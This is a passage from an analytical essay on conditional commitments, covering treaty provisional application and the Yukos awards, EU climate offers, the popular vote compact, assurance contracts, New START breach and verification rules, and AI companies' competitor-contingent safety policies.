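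In *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2017), the UN Secretariat reviewed more than 400 treaties between two parties and more than 40 larger ones. Some of these treaties have clauses that let a state go first by itself. For example, a government ratifying the conventions on landmines or cluster munitions could declare that it would observe the main ban at once. A country with no plans to use these weapons can tolerate that, but few governments would accept it for a weapon they relied on.

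A 2009 agreement on the European Court of Human Rights gave volunteers more protection. A reform of the court's procedures needed ratification by every member of the system, and only Russia had not ratified. The agreement let states accept parts of the reform without waiting for Russia, and those parts applied only to states that accepted them. The International Law Commission lists ten states that accepted early, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Russia ratified in February 2010, and the whole reform took effect that June, though the early start may have had little to do with Russia's decision.

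Provisional application can also remove the pressure to bring an agreement fully into force. Governments extended the 1994 agreement on tropical timber several times, although it never fully entered into force. Sometimes no state uses the option. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks allowed any state to apply it provisionally, but according to the UN Secretariat, none of its parties did so before it entered into force in 2001.

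### How Russia came to owe $50 billion under a treaty it never ratified

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in the 1990s. Under Article 45 (reproduced by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body), each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could opt out by making a declaration when it signed, but its investors then could not claim the benefits of provisional application in other countries. Russia did not opt out. The treaty went to the Russian parliament in August 1996, which never approved it, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards against Russia* (2020).

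Starting in December 2003, the Russian authorities made tax demands on the oil company Yukos that eventually exceeded $24 billion. They auctioned its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Three companies that had held most of its shares took Russia to arbitration in The Hague, arguing that it had expropriated their investment in breach of the treaty.

In July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay just over $50 billion, plus interest and costs: about $39.97 billion to Hulley Enterprises, $8.20 billion to Veteran Petroleum and $1.85 billion to Yukos Universal. *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (Bright, 2026), an English High Court judgment, gives the exact sums. The arbitrators had already deducted 25 percent because some tax fraud by Yukos contributed to the losses.

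Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, and the case depended largely on the limit in Article 45. Russia argued that the treaty's arbitration clause could not apply provisionally because Russian law did not provide for arbitration of that kind. A district court annulled the awards in April 2016 because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate, but an appeal court restored them in February 2020.

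The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) agreed with the appeal court on this point. Under its reading, a signatory escapes a provision only if its own law rules out applying that provision, or that type of provision, provisionally. Nobody had shown that Russian law contained such a rule. The shareholders had not argued for this reading before the arbitrators, but *Supreme Court confirms Tribunal's jurisdiction in Yukos case* (Meerdink, 2021), an account from the shareholders' law firm, notes that Dutch courts can uphold arbitrators' jurisdiction for reasons the arbitrators did not use. A government that signs such a clause therefore accepts whatever reading a court adopts decades later.

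The Supreme Court sent one question back to a lower court: whether the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. Russia lost on that too, and the Supreme Court dismissed its last appeal on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research centre.

The shareholders also went to court in London to collect there. In *Hulley Enterprises Limited & Ors v The Russian Federation*, Cockerill (2023) rejected Russia's claim to immunity and put the interest at about $2.5 million a day. In March 2026 the High Court held that the shareholders were entitled to judgment for the full damages plus compound interest (Transnational Dispute Management, *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation*, 2026). They still have to find Russian state property that a court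 will let them seize.

Leaving would not have helped Russia much. It gave notice in 2009 that it would not join the treaty, and its provisional application ended 60 days later. But Article 45 gives investments made during the provisional period another 20 years of protection.

Yukos is an extreme case, because the treaty let private investors bring claims and an agreement on AI might not. But it still gives a cautious government a reason not to sign anything with a provisional clause. Parliaments also have a reason to object. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court's adviser, who sided with the shareholders, acknowledged criticism that such clauses threaten the separation of powers.

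A safer clause would list the articles that apply early. It would bind only states that opt in, and only towards other states that have opted in. It would expire on a fixed date and specify whether anyone can bring a claim for breach.

### A modest duty now and a larger one if others match it

A party that commits everything at the start has nothing left to bargain with. In the Kyoto negotiations, Russia won extra forest credits by ratifying late, while countries that had ratified early had given up that leverage. One remedy is to give early signatories any concession that a later one obtains. Because each concession then goes to more parties, it is easier to refuse, but it does more damage to the treaty if it is granted anyway.

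In its 2010 climate offer, the European Union tried holding back part of its emissions cut. The offer repeated one that EU leaders had first made in March 2007. By 2020 the EU would cut emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level whatever anyone else did, and to 30 percent below if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

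The EU never moved to 30 percent. The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 ended in a political accord under which each country listed its own target. The American target was 17 percent below 2005 levels, which was only about 4 percent below 1990 levels, and it depended on a climate bill that the Senate never passed. Japan, one of the countries whose commitments the EU was waiting for, offered 25 percent below 1990 levels, provided that all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement.

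The wording made this worse because the EU did not say which countries had to act, or whether "comparable" referred to percentages, costs or emissions per person. Japan's 25 percent was more than the EU's unconditional 20, but it was unclear whether a target with its own condition counted as a commitment. The EU's governments would have to decide this themselves, and they disagreed about whether they wanted the larger cut. In 2010, British, French and German ministers argued for going to 30 percent, while Poland, which relied heavily on coal, opposed it. The increase was not automatic either, because EU law required the European Commission to report and propose new legislation after a suitable international agreement. Another government could therefore do what it thought the EU had asked without the EU making the extra cut.

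Clearer wording probably wouldn't have been enough, because no plausible formula would have treated the American target as comparable. The extra ten percentage points on offer were also unlikely to change a vote in the US Senate, since they came to only roughly 560 million tonnes a year, about one percent of world emissions.

The threat to withhold the larger cut also became less believable. After the recession, the Commission estimated in May 2010 that a 20 percent cut would cost €48 billion a year, down from €70 billion, and that a 30 percent cut would cost €81 billion. By 2020, emissions from the 27 countries now in the EU were about 31 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. This device works only if others want the larger commitment and the early mover would refuse to take it on without them.

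### Laws that start together

American states have made a conditional commitment through ordinary legislation. Nearly every state gives all its votes in the Electoral College, which elects the president, to the candidate who wins that state. Under the National Popular Vote compact, member states would instead give their electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. They must do so only once the members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

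Maryland was the first state to join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in 2007, and has not had to change how it appoints electors. When Maine joined in April 2024, the total reached 209 electoral votes from 17 states and the District of Columbia, 61 short of the 270 needed for the compact to take effect.

The compact lets a state repeal its law at any time, but a repeal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president has qualified for office. Those six months begin on 20 July of an election year, and the compact applies to that election only if its members hold 270 electoral votes on that date. States can therefore leave until the others have to rely on them, and are then bound through the campaign, the vote and the count. If enough of them leave before that date, the duty lapses for everyone, so no member has to perform alone.

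This removes almost all of the disadvantage of performing alone, but it gives a reluctant state no reason to join. Nearly all the members have been states that Democrats usually win, and these are easier to recruit than the Republican or closely divided states needed to reach 270. States can also change their minds while they wait, and in a 2020 referendum Colorado's voters chose only narrowly to stay in the compact. Because the lock on withdrawal has never operated, nobody knows whether a court would enforce it against a state whose legislature repealed the law in August of an election year. Opponents also argue that the compact needs the consent of Congress.

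### Secrecy until enough people have signed

Maryland could join publicly without much risk, but an employee who publicly offers to stop work may risk a lot. Under a proposal published online in May 2026, researchers at leading AI companies would pledge to stop improving AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Researchers would first answer a survey about what conditions they would accept. A website would then show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the people or the companies.

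Pledgers would have good reason to stay anonymous. They could lose their jobs, and a researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. But the organisers need to confirm that pledgers work where they claim to, and the proposal's author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without some risk. A leak before the pledge reached its threshold would expose people who did not yet have the protection of numbers.

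Secrecy also makes the pledge harder to enforce. The website would count pledges, but a researcher is protected by the number of colleagues who actually walk out. Suppose a walkout is safe for participants only if 800 people join, and 60 percent of pledgers keep their word. A threshold of 800 pledges would then produce a walkout of 480 people. The threshold would have to be about 1,330, and nobody knows in advance what percentage will keep their word.

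A trusted third party could hold the pledgers' names and publish them all once the threshold was met. Breaking the pledge would then be embarrassing, so more people might keep it. But publication would also expose everyone when the danger was greatest, before anyone could see whether the others had stopped. It would help with both problems if the third party first gave pledgers a final, private chance to confirm, and published the names only if enough of them did.

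Even a successful walkout might not slow AI much. If it covered only the leading companies, competitors a few months behind could overtake them during a year-long pause. Progress may also depend more on computing power than on any particular researchers.

Governments can use this device only during negotiations, since parliaments normally debate and approve treaties in public. Each government could privately tell a mediator which others must join before it will. The mediator would announce a deal only if the answers were compatible, and a government whose terms nobody could meet would have revealed nothing to its rivals.

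### Payment if the threshold fails

Many crowdfunding campaigns use an assurance contract, in which supporters pay only if enough others do. They can't lose their money to a failed campaign, but they gain nothing by supporting one they expect to fail. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed.

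The ten-party example shows the effect. Suppose the treaty needs all ten, and a sponsor promises 1 to each signer if it fails.

| | A party that signs gets | A party that refuses gets |
|---|---|---|
| All nine others sign | 20 | 0 |
| At least one other refuses | 1 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the bottom row would be 0 and 0, and everyone could reasonably refuse to sign. With it, signing is better whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. All ten sign, so the sponsor pays nothing. The most it could owe is 9, if exactly one party refuses.

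The bonus is less effective with a threshold of seven. It prevents nobody signing from being a stable outcome, because a single signer would get 1. But a party that expects seven others to sign still does better by staying out, so the bonus doesn't determine which three parties free-ride.

The bonus has to be larger than what a signer would waste on preparation. If each party spends 2 preparing, a bonus of 3 leaves a signer 1 ahead when the treaty fails, and the most the sponsor might have to pay rises to 27. But a very large bonus would make failure attractive. With a bonus of 25, nine signers would each get more from a failed treaty than the 20 they would get from a successful one, so they could afford to bribe the tenth party to refuse.

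Accidents also cost the sponsor money. If each party again has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to sign, a bonus of 1 in a treaty that needs all ten parties would cost the sponsor about 5.5 on average, including the times it pays nothing.

In laboratory crowdfunding experiments published in 2021, Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas offered the bonus only to people who contributed early. This worked about as well as offering it to everyone and cost less. Bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. However, the participants were risking small amounts of money, and money could fully compensate them.

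That limits where the device is useful. A foundation could put money in escrow to cover the legal fees or lost wages of researchers who sign a pledge that fails, but no sponsor could plausibly compensate a country for falling behind in a military technology. For states, a bonus makes more sense as a way to repay the cost of inspectors and new agencies.

### Enforcement that doesn't frighten early movers

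A commitment can be enforceable without deterring early movers if the duty begins only when the others are bound too. Penalties after that point should even attract an honest early mover, because it has the most to lose if the others don't perform. Strong enforcement before that point deters early movers, and the Yukos case may well have that effect.

Some honest parties will still worry about having to break the promise later, perhaps after a change of government. Suppose a developer in the two-party game thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this. It gains 2 from the deal if it keeps the promise, and gains nothing and pays the penalty if it breaks it. Joining is still worthwhile if the penalty is below 8, so the penalty of 2 that helped to deter cheating in the earlier example would not deter this developer from joining.

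The dates in an agreement matter more than the size of the penalty. Parties should be free to withdraw until the threshold is met, then locked in for long enough that everyone can start together. Someone other than the parties should certify that the threshold has been met, so that no government can decide for itself whether its own condition is satisfied, as European governments could have done. Consent should expire if the threshold is not met within a stated period. The compact's withdrawal rule comes closest to this design, although it has no expiry date. None of these dates helps if a party can cheat undetected once the agreement takes effect.

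Irreversible preparation is a harder problem. If a country has to close a chip factory before the duty starts and its rival never joins, a right to withdraw does little good because the country can't get the factory back. Drafters can split such a duty into stages, starting with steps that a country can reverse and requiring the closure only after the rival has completed the earlier stages. If the work can't be divided this way, the early mover has to accept the risk or find someone to insure it.

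## Checking that others comply, and ending the duty when they do not

The parties to a treaty can look up when a state joined, because joining involves handing over a dated document, but they have to detect secret breaches themselves, and the state responsible will usually deny them. A draft treaty therefore has to settle who decides that a party has failed to comply and what the others may then do about it.

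### Who decides

The depositary is the natural choice for deciding whether enough states have joined. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, it must act impartially, and it informs the states concerned once it has received the number of ratifications the treaty requires. But it has no inspectors and no authority to rule that a party is cheating, so someone else must decide whether a condition about conduct, such as "once the others have stopped", has been met.

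If the treaty names no judge, each party decides for itself whether another has broken it. This is quick, but a government that wants to leave will be tempted to find a breach, and a nervous one may see a breach that never happened. The Vienna Convention's procedure is meant to slow both down. A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty because of a breach must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can usually start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

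A joint commission with members from each side can examine secret data and clear up technical misunderstandings. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, set one up. But such a commission can act only if both sides agree, so the accused party has a veto. The accused party can also refuse to attend, as Russia eventually did.

A court is more impartial, but it needs jurisdiction and is slow. Greece objected in April 2008 to what is now North Macedonia joining NATO, and the International Court of Justice did not rule the objection unlawful until December 2011.

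Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto helped the accuser. If a participant complained to the United Nations Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the step invalid. A drafter can borrow the idea by stating what happens if the decision-maker is deadlocked, but a single mistaken or dishonest accuser can then end the arrangement.

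### What the other parties may lawfully do

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with more parties, the others can do this if they all agree. Without that agreement, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the state in breach.

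That last rule works badly for arms limits, because a country can't build missiles that count only against the state that cheated.

Article 60(2)(c) solves this problem for treaties in which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position. After such a breach, any party except the defaulter may suspend the treaty between itself and all other parties. The rule permits suspension but not termination, and each state decides separately whether to use it.

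The effect of one breach depends on the agreement. In the ten-party example, suppose seven parties have joined and one cheats. The other six still get 18 − 10 = 8 each, which is better than the 0 they would get by giving up. If only four have joined and one cheats, the other three get 9 − 10 = −1 each, so they would rather stop. Arms limits between rivals are usually closer to the four-party case, because one country's hidden arsenal can outweigh everyone else's restraint.

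A state can also respond with a countermeasure, a step that would normally break one of its own obligations but is lawful because it is meant to make another state stop a violation. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other to comply, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It doesn't require a material breach, but the treaty stays in force and the countermeasure must end when the violation does.

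Withdrawal does not require accusing another party of a breach. Under the *New START Treaty*, either country could leave if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe those events and give three months' notice, which is a short period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an analysis of 86 agreements in which even four months ranks at the 28th percentile.

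Notice periods can cause disputes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day of the three months' notice left. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to wait only that last day. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A draft should specify that a state which cancels its notice must give the full notice period again if it later decides to withdraw.

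### "You failed first"

Greece's neighbour called itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object if the country joined international organisations as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece objected to the country's NATO membership anyway, and the country sued.

Greece denied breaking the accord but added that, if it had, its neighbour's earlier violations justified the breach. It relied on Article 60, the law of countermeasures and an older principle, *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, under which a party need not perform a contract that the other side has not performed. Greece claimed that a state using this principle didn't have to give notice or prove the violation beforehand.

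In *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice considered Greece's complaints about school textbooks, billboards, the renaming of an airport and many other matters, and found one violation. In 2004 an army regiment of what is now North Macedonia had used a symbol that the accord banned. The country stopped using it in that way the same year, after Greece complained.

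This was not enough for any of the three defences. The incident was too minor to be a material breach, and Greece had not shown that its objection in 2008 was a response to it. The objection could not be a countermeasure either, because the violation had ended four years earlier, leaving nothing to stop. The judges held, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken the accord.

Greece had also accused its neighbour of negotiating in bad faith about the name. The judges replied that 16 years without agreement did not prove bad faith. In March 2008 the neighbour had been willing to hold a referendum on a mediator's proposal, and Greece had rejected it. A government that makes its duty depend on a rival "negotiating in good faith" may therefore find it very hard to show that the condition has failed.

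The court did not decide whether the *exceptio* still exists as a separate defence alongside Article 60. Judge Simma thought it had missed an opportunity to clarify the point (*Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Simma*, 2011). The general law may not make each side's duty depend on the other's performance, so a drafter who wants that should write it into the text.

Greece's neighbour gained little from winning the case. The court declared that Greece had acted unlawfully but declined to order it not to repeat the conduct, since courts presume that states will act in good faith. The country joined NATO only in 2020, after agreeing to change its name to North Macedonia.

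### What New START's inspections added

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed.

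Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, and the treaty restricted attempts to hide them. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, and some carry several, so the two countries relied on inspectors for that. Each side had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to an American government statement reported in Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia’s suspension of new START treaty “invalid”*. Up to ten of these took place at bases with deployed weapons, where the host declared how many warheads each missile carried and the inspectors picked one missile to check.

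Random checks can deter cheating even if inspectors check only ten missiles a year. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles. Inspectors who checked ten at random would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If the country put them on 10 percent, the chance would be 65 percent. Both figures are above the one-third chance that was enough to deter cheating in the two-developer game, though the comparison is only a rough guide.

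If a country expected its own actions to look suspicious, the treaty also required it to take steps to avoid a misunderstanding, for example by explaining the actions in advance.

### Russia's suspension and the American response

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused. In early 2023, the American government formally found that Russia was not complying. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that the Russian foreign ministry ruled out concessions until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy towards Russia". In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

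The treaty had no suspension clause, and Russia did not use the withdrawal clause. According to an analysis on Lawfare, an American legal website, the suspension was invalid, and Russia preserved the treaty so that it could trade its compliance for American concessions over Ukraine.

The Greek case helps explain why Russia's position was weak. A state that relies on Article 60 has to show that the other side broke an essential provision of the treaty and that its own action is a response to that breach. American support for Ukraine broke no provision of New START. Russia also complained about how the United States had converted some of its launchers, which would have been a better ground if Russia could have shown that the conversions were a material breach.

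The United States chose countermeasures, which the US Department of State described in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces. In June it also stopped notifying Russia when it moved missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and began withholding data from missile tests. It told Russia in advance, offered to reverse every step if Russia complied again, and stayed within the treaty's limits.

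These countermeasures followed the legal rules closely, but Russia didn't resume inspections. One likely reason is that they did Russia little harm. Russia had not asked to send a team to the United States since February 2020, so closing American bases to its inspectors took away a right it wasn't using. When two countries withhold information from each other, the more secretive one usually loses less. The United States could have responded more forcefully by exceeding the limit of 1,550 warheads, but that would have ended the part of the treaty that both sides still claimed to observe.

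By January 2025 the American government was telling Congress that it could not confirm Russia had stayed within the warhead limit in 2024, and that Russia might at times have exceeded it by a small number of warheads.

### The offer of September 2025

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance of deterrence. He pointed to American plans for missile defence.

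Putin did not say what would count as accepting his offer. In October President Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea. After the Mali case, a court would be unlikely to treat such a remark as a promise, and neither government treated it as one. By the time the treaty expired, Trump had ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Axios reported that negotiators had discussed informally observing the limits for at least six months. But Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an extension could only be formal, although Russia had not asked for a formal agreement in September.

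The American government refused, saying that Russia had grossly violated the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, also pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons, neither of which the treaty limited. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible.

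The offer's one-year promise about missiles and launchers was both checkable and easy to keep, because building many new silos or submarines takes years and satellites would probably show it. Its promise about warheads was much weaker. Fox News cites estimates that each country has roughly 4,000 warheads and has deployed about 1,700 of them on long-range weapons. The deployed figure doesn't prove a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. But both countries had many more in storage, and without inspections neither could be sure that the other was leaving them there.

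The condition about the balance of deterrence caused a further problem, because Russia alone would have judged whether the United States had met it. A new missile defence test could have released Russia from its promise, even if every American weapon stayed within the limits.

The offer still had some value as a stopgap, because it would have kept agreed numbers in place while the two sides negotiated, and the United States could have left at any time. An exchange of notes could have fixed a start date, removed the vague condition and asked Russia to resume the data exchange as a test of its intentions. If Russia had refused, the United States would have learned something about those intentions and given up almost nothing.

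In August 2026, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said the two countries were holding no dialogue and Russia saw no point in new initiatives. In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed in a joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement contains no steps towards limits.

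Trump said on the morning of the meeting that China was willing to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, this is another conditional offer with no agreed way to check compliance.

Another idea is for all three countries to promise voluntarily to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) argues that China might accept, because it would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. But for the same reason, the promise would hardly restrain China.

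### One false alarm and one real breach

A conditional duty can end in two main ways when another party fails to comply. Under automatic lapse, it ends as soon as a specified event occurs. For example, under the reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a state's duty not to use gas ended towards an enemy that used it. Under a graduated response, the injured party gives notice, waits for an explanation and suspends minor duties before the main one.

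New START's history includes both an innocent interruption of inspections and a deliberate refusal to allow them. The table compares what happened with what would have happened under a hypothetical clause that ended the treaty's limits after six months without inspections.

| | Automatic lapse after six months | Graduated response |
|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic halts inspections, March 2020** | The limits end in about September 2020, although neither side has accused the other of using the halt to cheat | The two sides accept the interruption and extend the treaty in February 2021 |
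| **Russia refuses an inspection, August 2022** | The limits end in about February 2023, and both countries are free to add weapons | The United States withholds data and access; the limits remain until February 2026, but nobody can verify the warheads |

The graduated response was plainly better during the pandemic. After the real breach, it preserved the limits for about three more years but left the United States relying on a promise it could no longer check. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many warheads Russia secretly added, which outsiders don't know.

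The two-developer game can be used to weigh the two kinds of mistake if its payoffs are treated as monthly amounts. Suppose A receives an alarm halfway through a twelve-month pause. If the alarm is false and the pause lapses at once, A gets 1 a month instead of 3 for six months and loses 12. If the alarm is real and a graduated response takes two months, A gets 0 a month instead of 1 for those two months and loses 2. On these numbers, automatic lapse is better only if more than 86 percent of alarms are real. Even with only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, a pause that lapses at the first alarm has just a 54 percent chance of lasting the year.

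But a graduated response must not make cheating worthwhile. Suppose A detects cheating immediately and its response takes two months. With six months left, B would get 18 by complying and 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. With three months left, B gets 9 either way, and after that it gains by cheating. The response has to become faster as the end approaches, or the parties have to agree on an extension well before then. If a two-month lead would give the cheating party a lasting advantage, a two-month response is too slow at any stage.

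A drafter can combine the two approaches. Automatic lapse suits events that nobody can sensibly dispute, such as a formal notice of withdrawal. Satellite pictures and unusual data need interpretation, so they should lead to questions before the duty ends.

### Clauses for the draft

Article 60 lets states write their own rules for a breach. An agreement between two countries could use the following rules, with shorter periods if one side could build up an advantage quickly.

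1. **Evidence.** "A party may report a suspected breach on the basis of inspections, exchanged data or its own observations. It shall give the other party enough evidence to answer the report." Intelligence agencies will dislike the second sentence, but an innocent party can't clear itself of an accusation it isn't allowed to see.
2. **Notice.** "The reporting party shall send its report in writing within 30 days of discovering the facts, and shall name the provision concerned." This prevents a government from saving up old complaints and producing them when it wants an excuse.
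3. **Time to cure.** "The other party shall explain or correct the matter within 14 days and shall admit inspectors during that time." A party that refuses to admit inspectors should lose the rest of the 14 days.
4. **Decision-maker.** "If the parties still disagree, a panel of three experts shall decide within 14 days. If it does not, the reporting party may proceed as if the panel had confirmed the breach." The parties should appoint the panel when they sign, since an accused party could otherwise delay the appointments. They should also choose the fallback carefully, because it favours the accuser.
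5. **Partial suspension.** "The reporting party may suspend the duties listed in the annex. If the breach continues for 30 days, it may suspend the main limit." The annex should contain things the other side would miss. With the earlier periods, the main limit can end no sooner than 58 days after the report if the accused party and the panel use all their time.
6. **Return.** "Suspension shall end 14 days after inspectors confirm that the breach has ended. The parties need not ratify the agreement again." Without this clause, a party that has corrected its mistake may have to persuade a hostile parliament to approve the whole agreement a second time.

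An agreement with more members must also specify whether one party's breach releases all the others. In the ten-party example, the duty should survive as long as at least four parties still comply.

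## What AI companies have promised on condition that rivals do the same

AI companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do in safety policies, a founding charter and public essays. To compare these promises, it helps to ask what the company must do, what triggers the duty, who decides that it has been triggered, and how the company can change the text. An AI company usually settles all four itself, whereas the parties to a treaty control its text together and a depositary counts the ratifications.

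### A promise that applied whatever rivals did

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as an if-then commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These protect against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights by criminals and most other attackers.

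If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards or an adequate substitute in place, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were ready. If it could not show that a model fell below the danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government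 to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. Many readers nevertheless thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Why Anthropic divided the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever its competitors do, but says it cannot commit alone to following the recommendations. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

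Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to the most dangerous models. If a model could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise governments on the threat. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even such a team would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Meeting that recommendation would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that covers theft by states. According to Williams and Freund, that standard now appears only among the recommendations.

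Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had been slow to act on safety. A single company might also be unable to implement the strongest safeguards, since RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

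The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In the policy's version log, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. The sequence shows the strain on a company that sets a threshold, applies it and bears the consequences of crossing it. It is not evidence that Anthropic hid a danger, because the company had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

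### Three commitments about competitors

Version 3.0 also introduced, in an appendix, what Anthropic calls competitor-contingent commitments. They remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads** | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
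| **Competitors are safe** | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic about the same or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

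Only the second is close to a conditional commitment as defined earlier, and even that one depends only on competitors being safe, not on their having committed to anything. The first depends on competitors being behind, so Anthropic can use a lead for safety only while the lead lasts. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers anything under three months insignificant. If its competitors keep up their pace, it can delay for at most five months. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, and the duty is easier to end than to trigger, since it begins only with clear evidence that nobody else is close but ends when Anthropic stops believing that it is far enough ahead.

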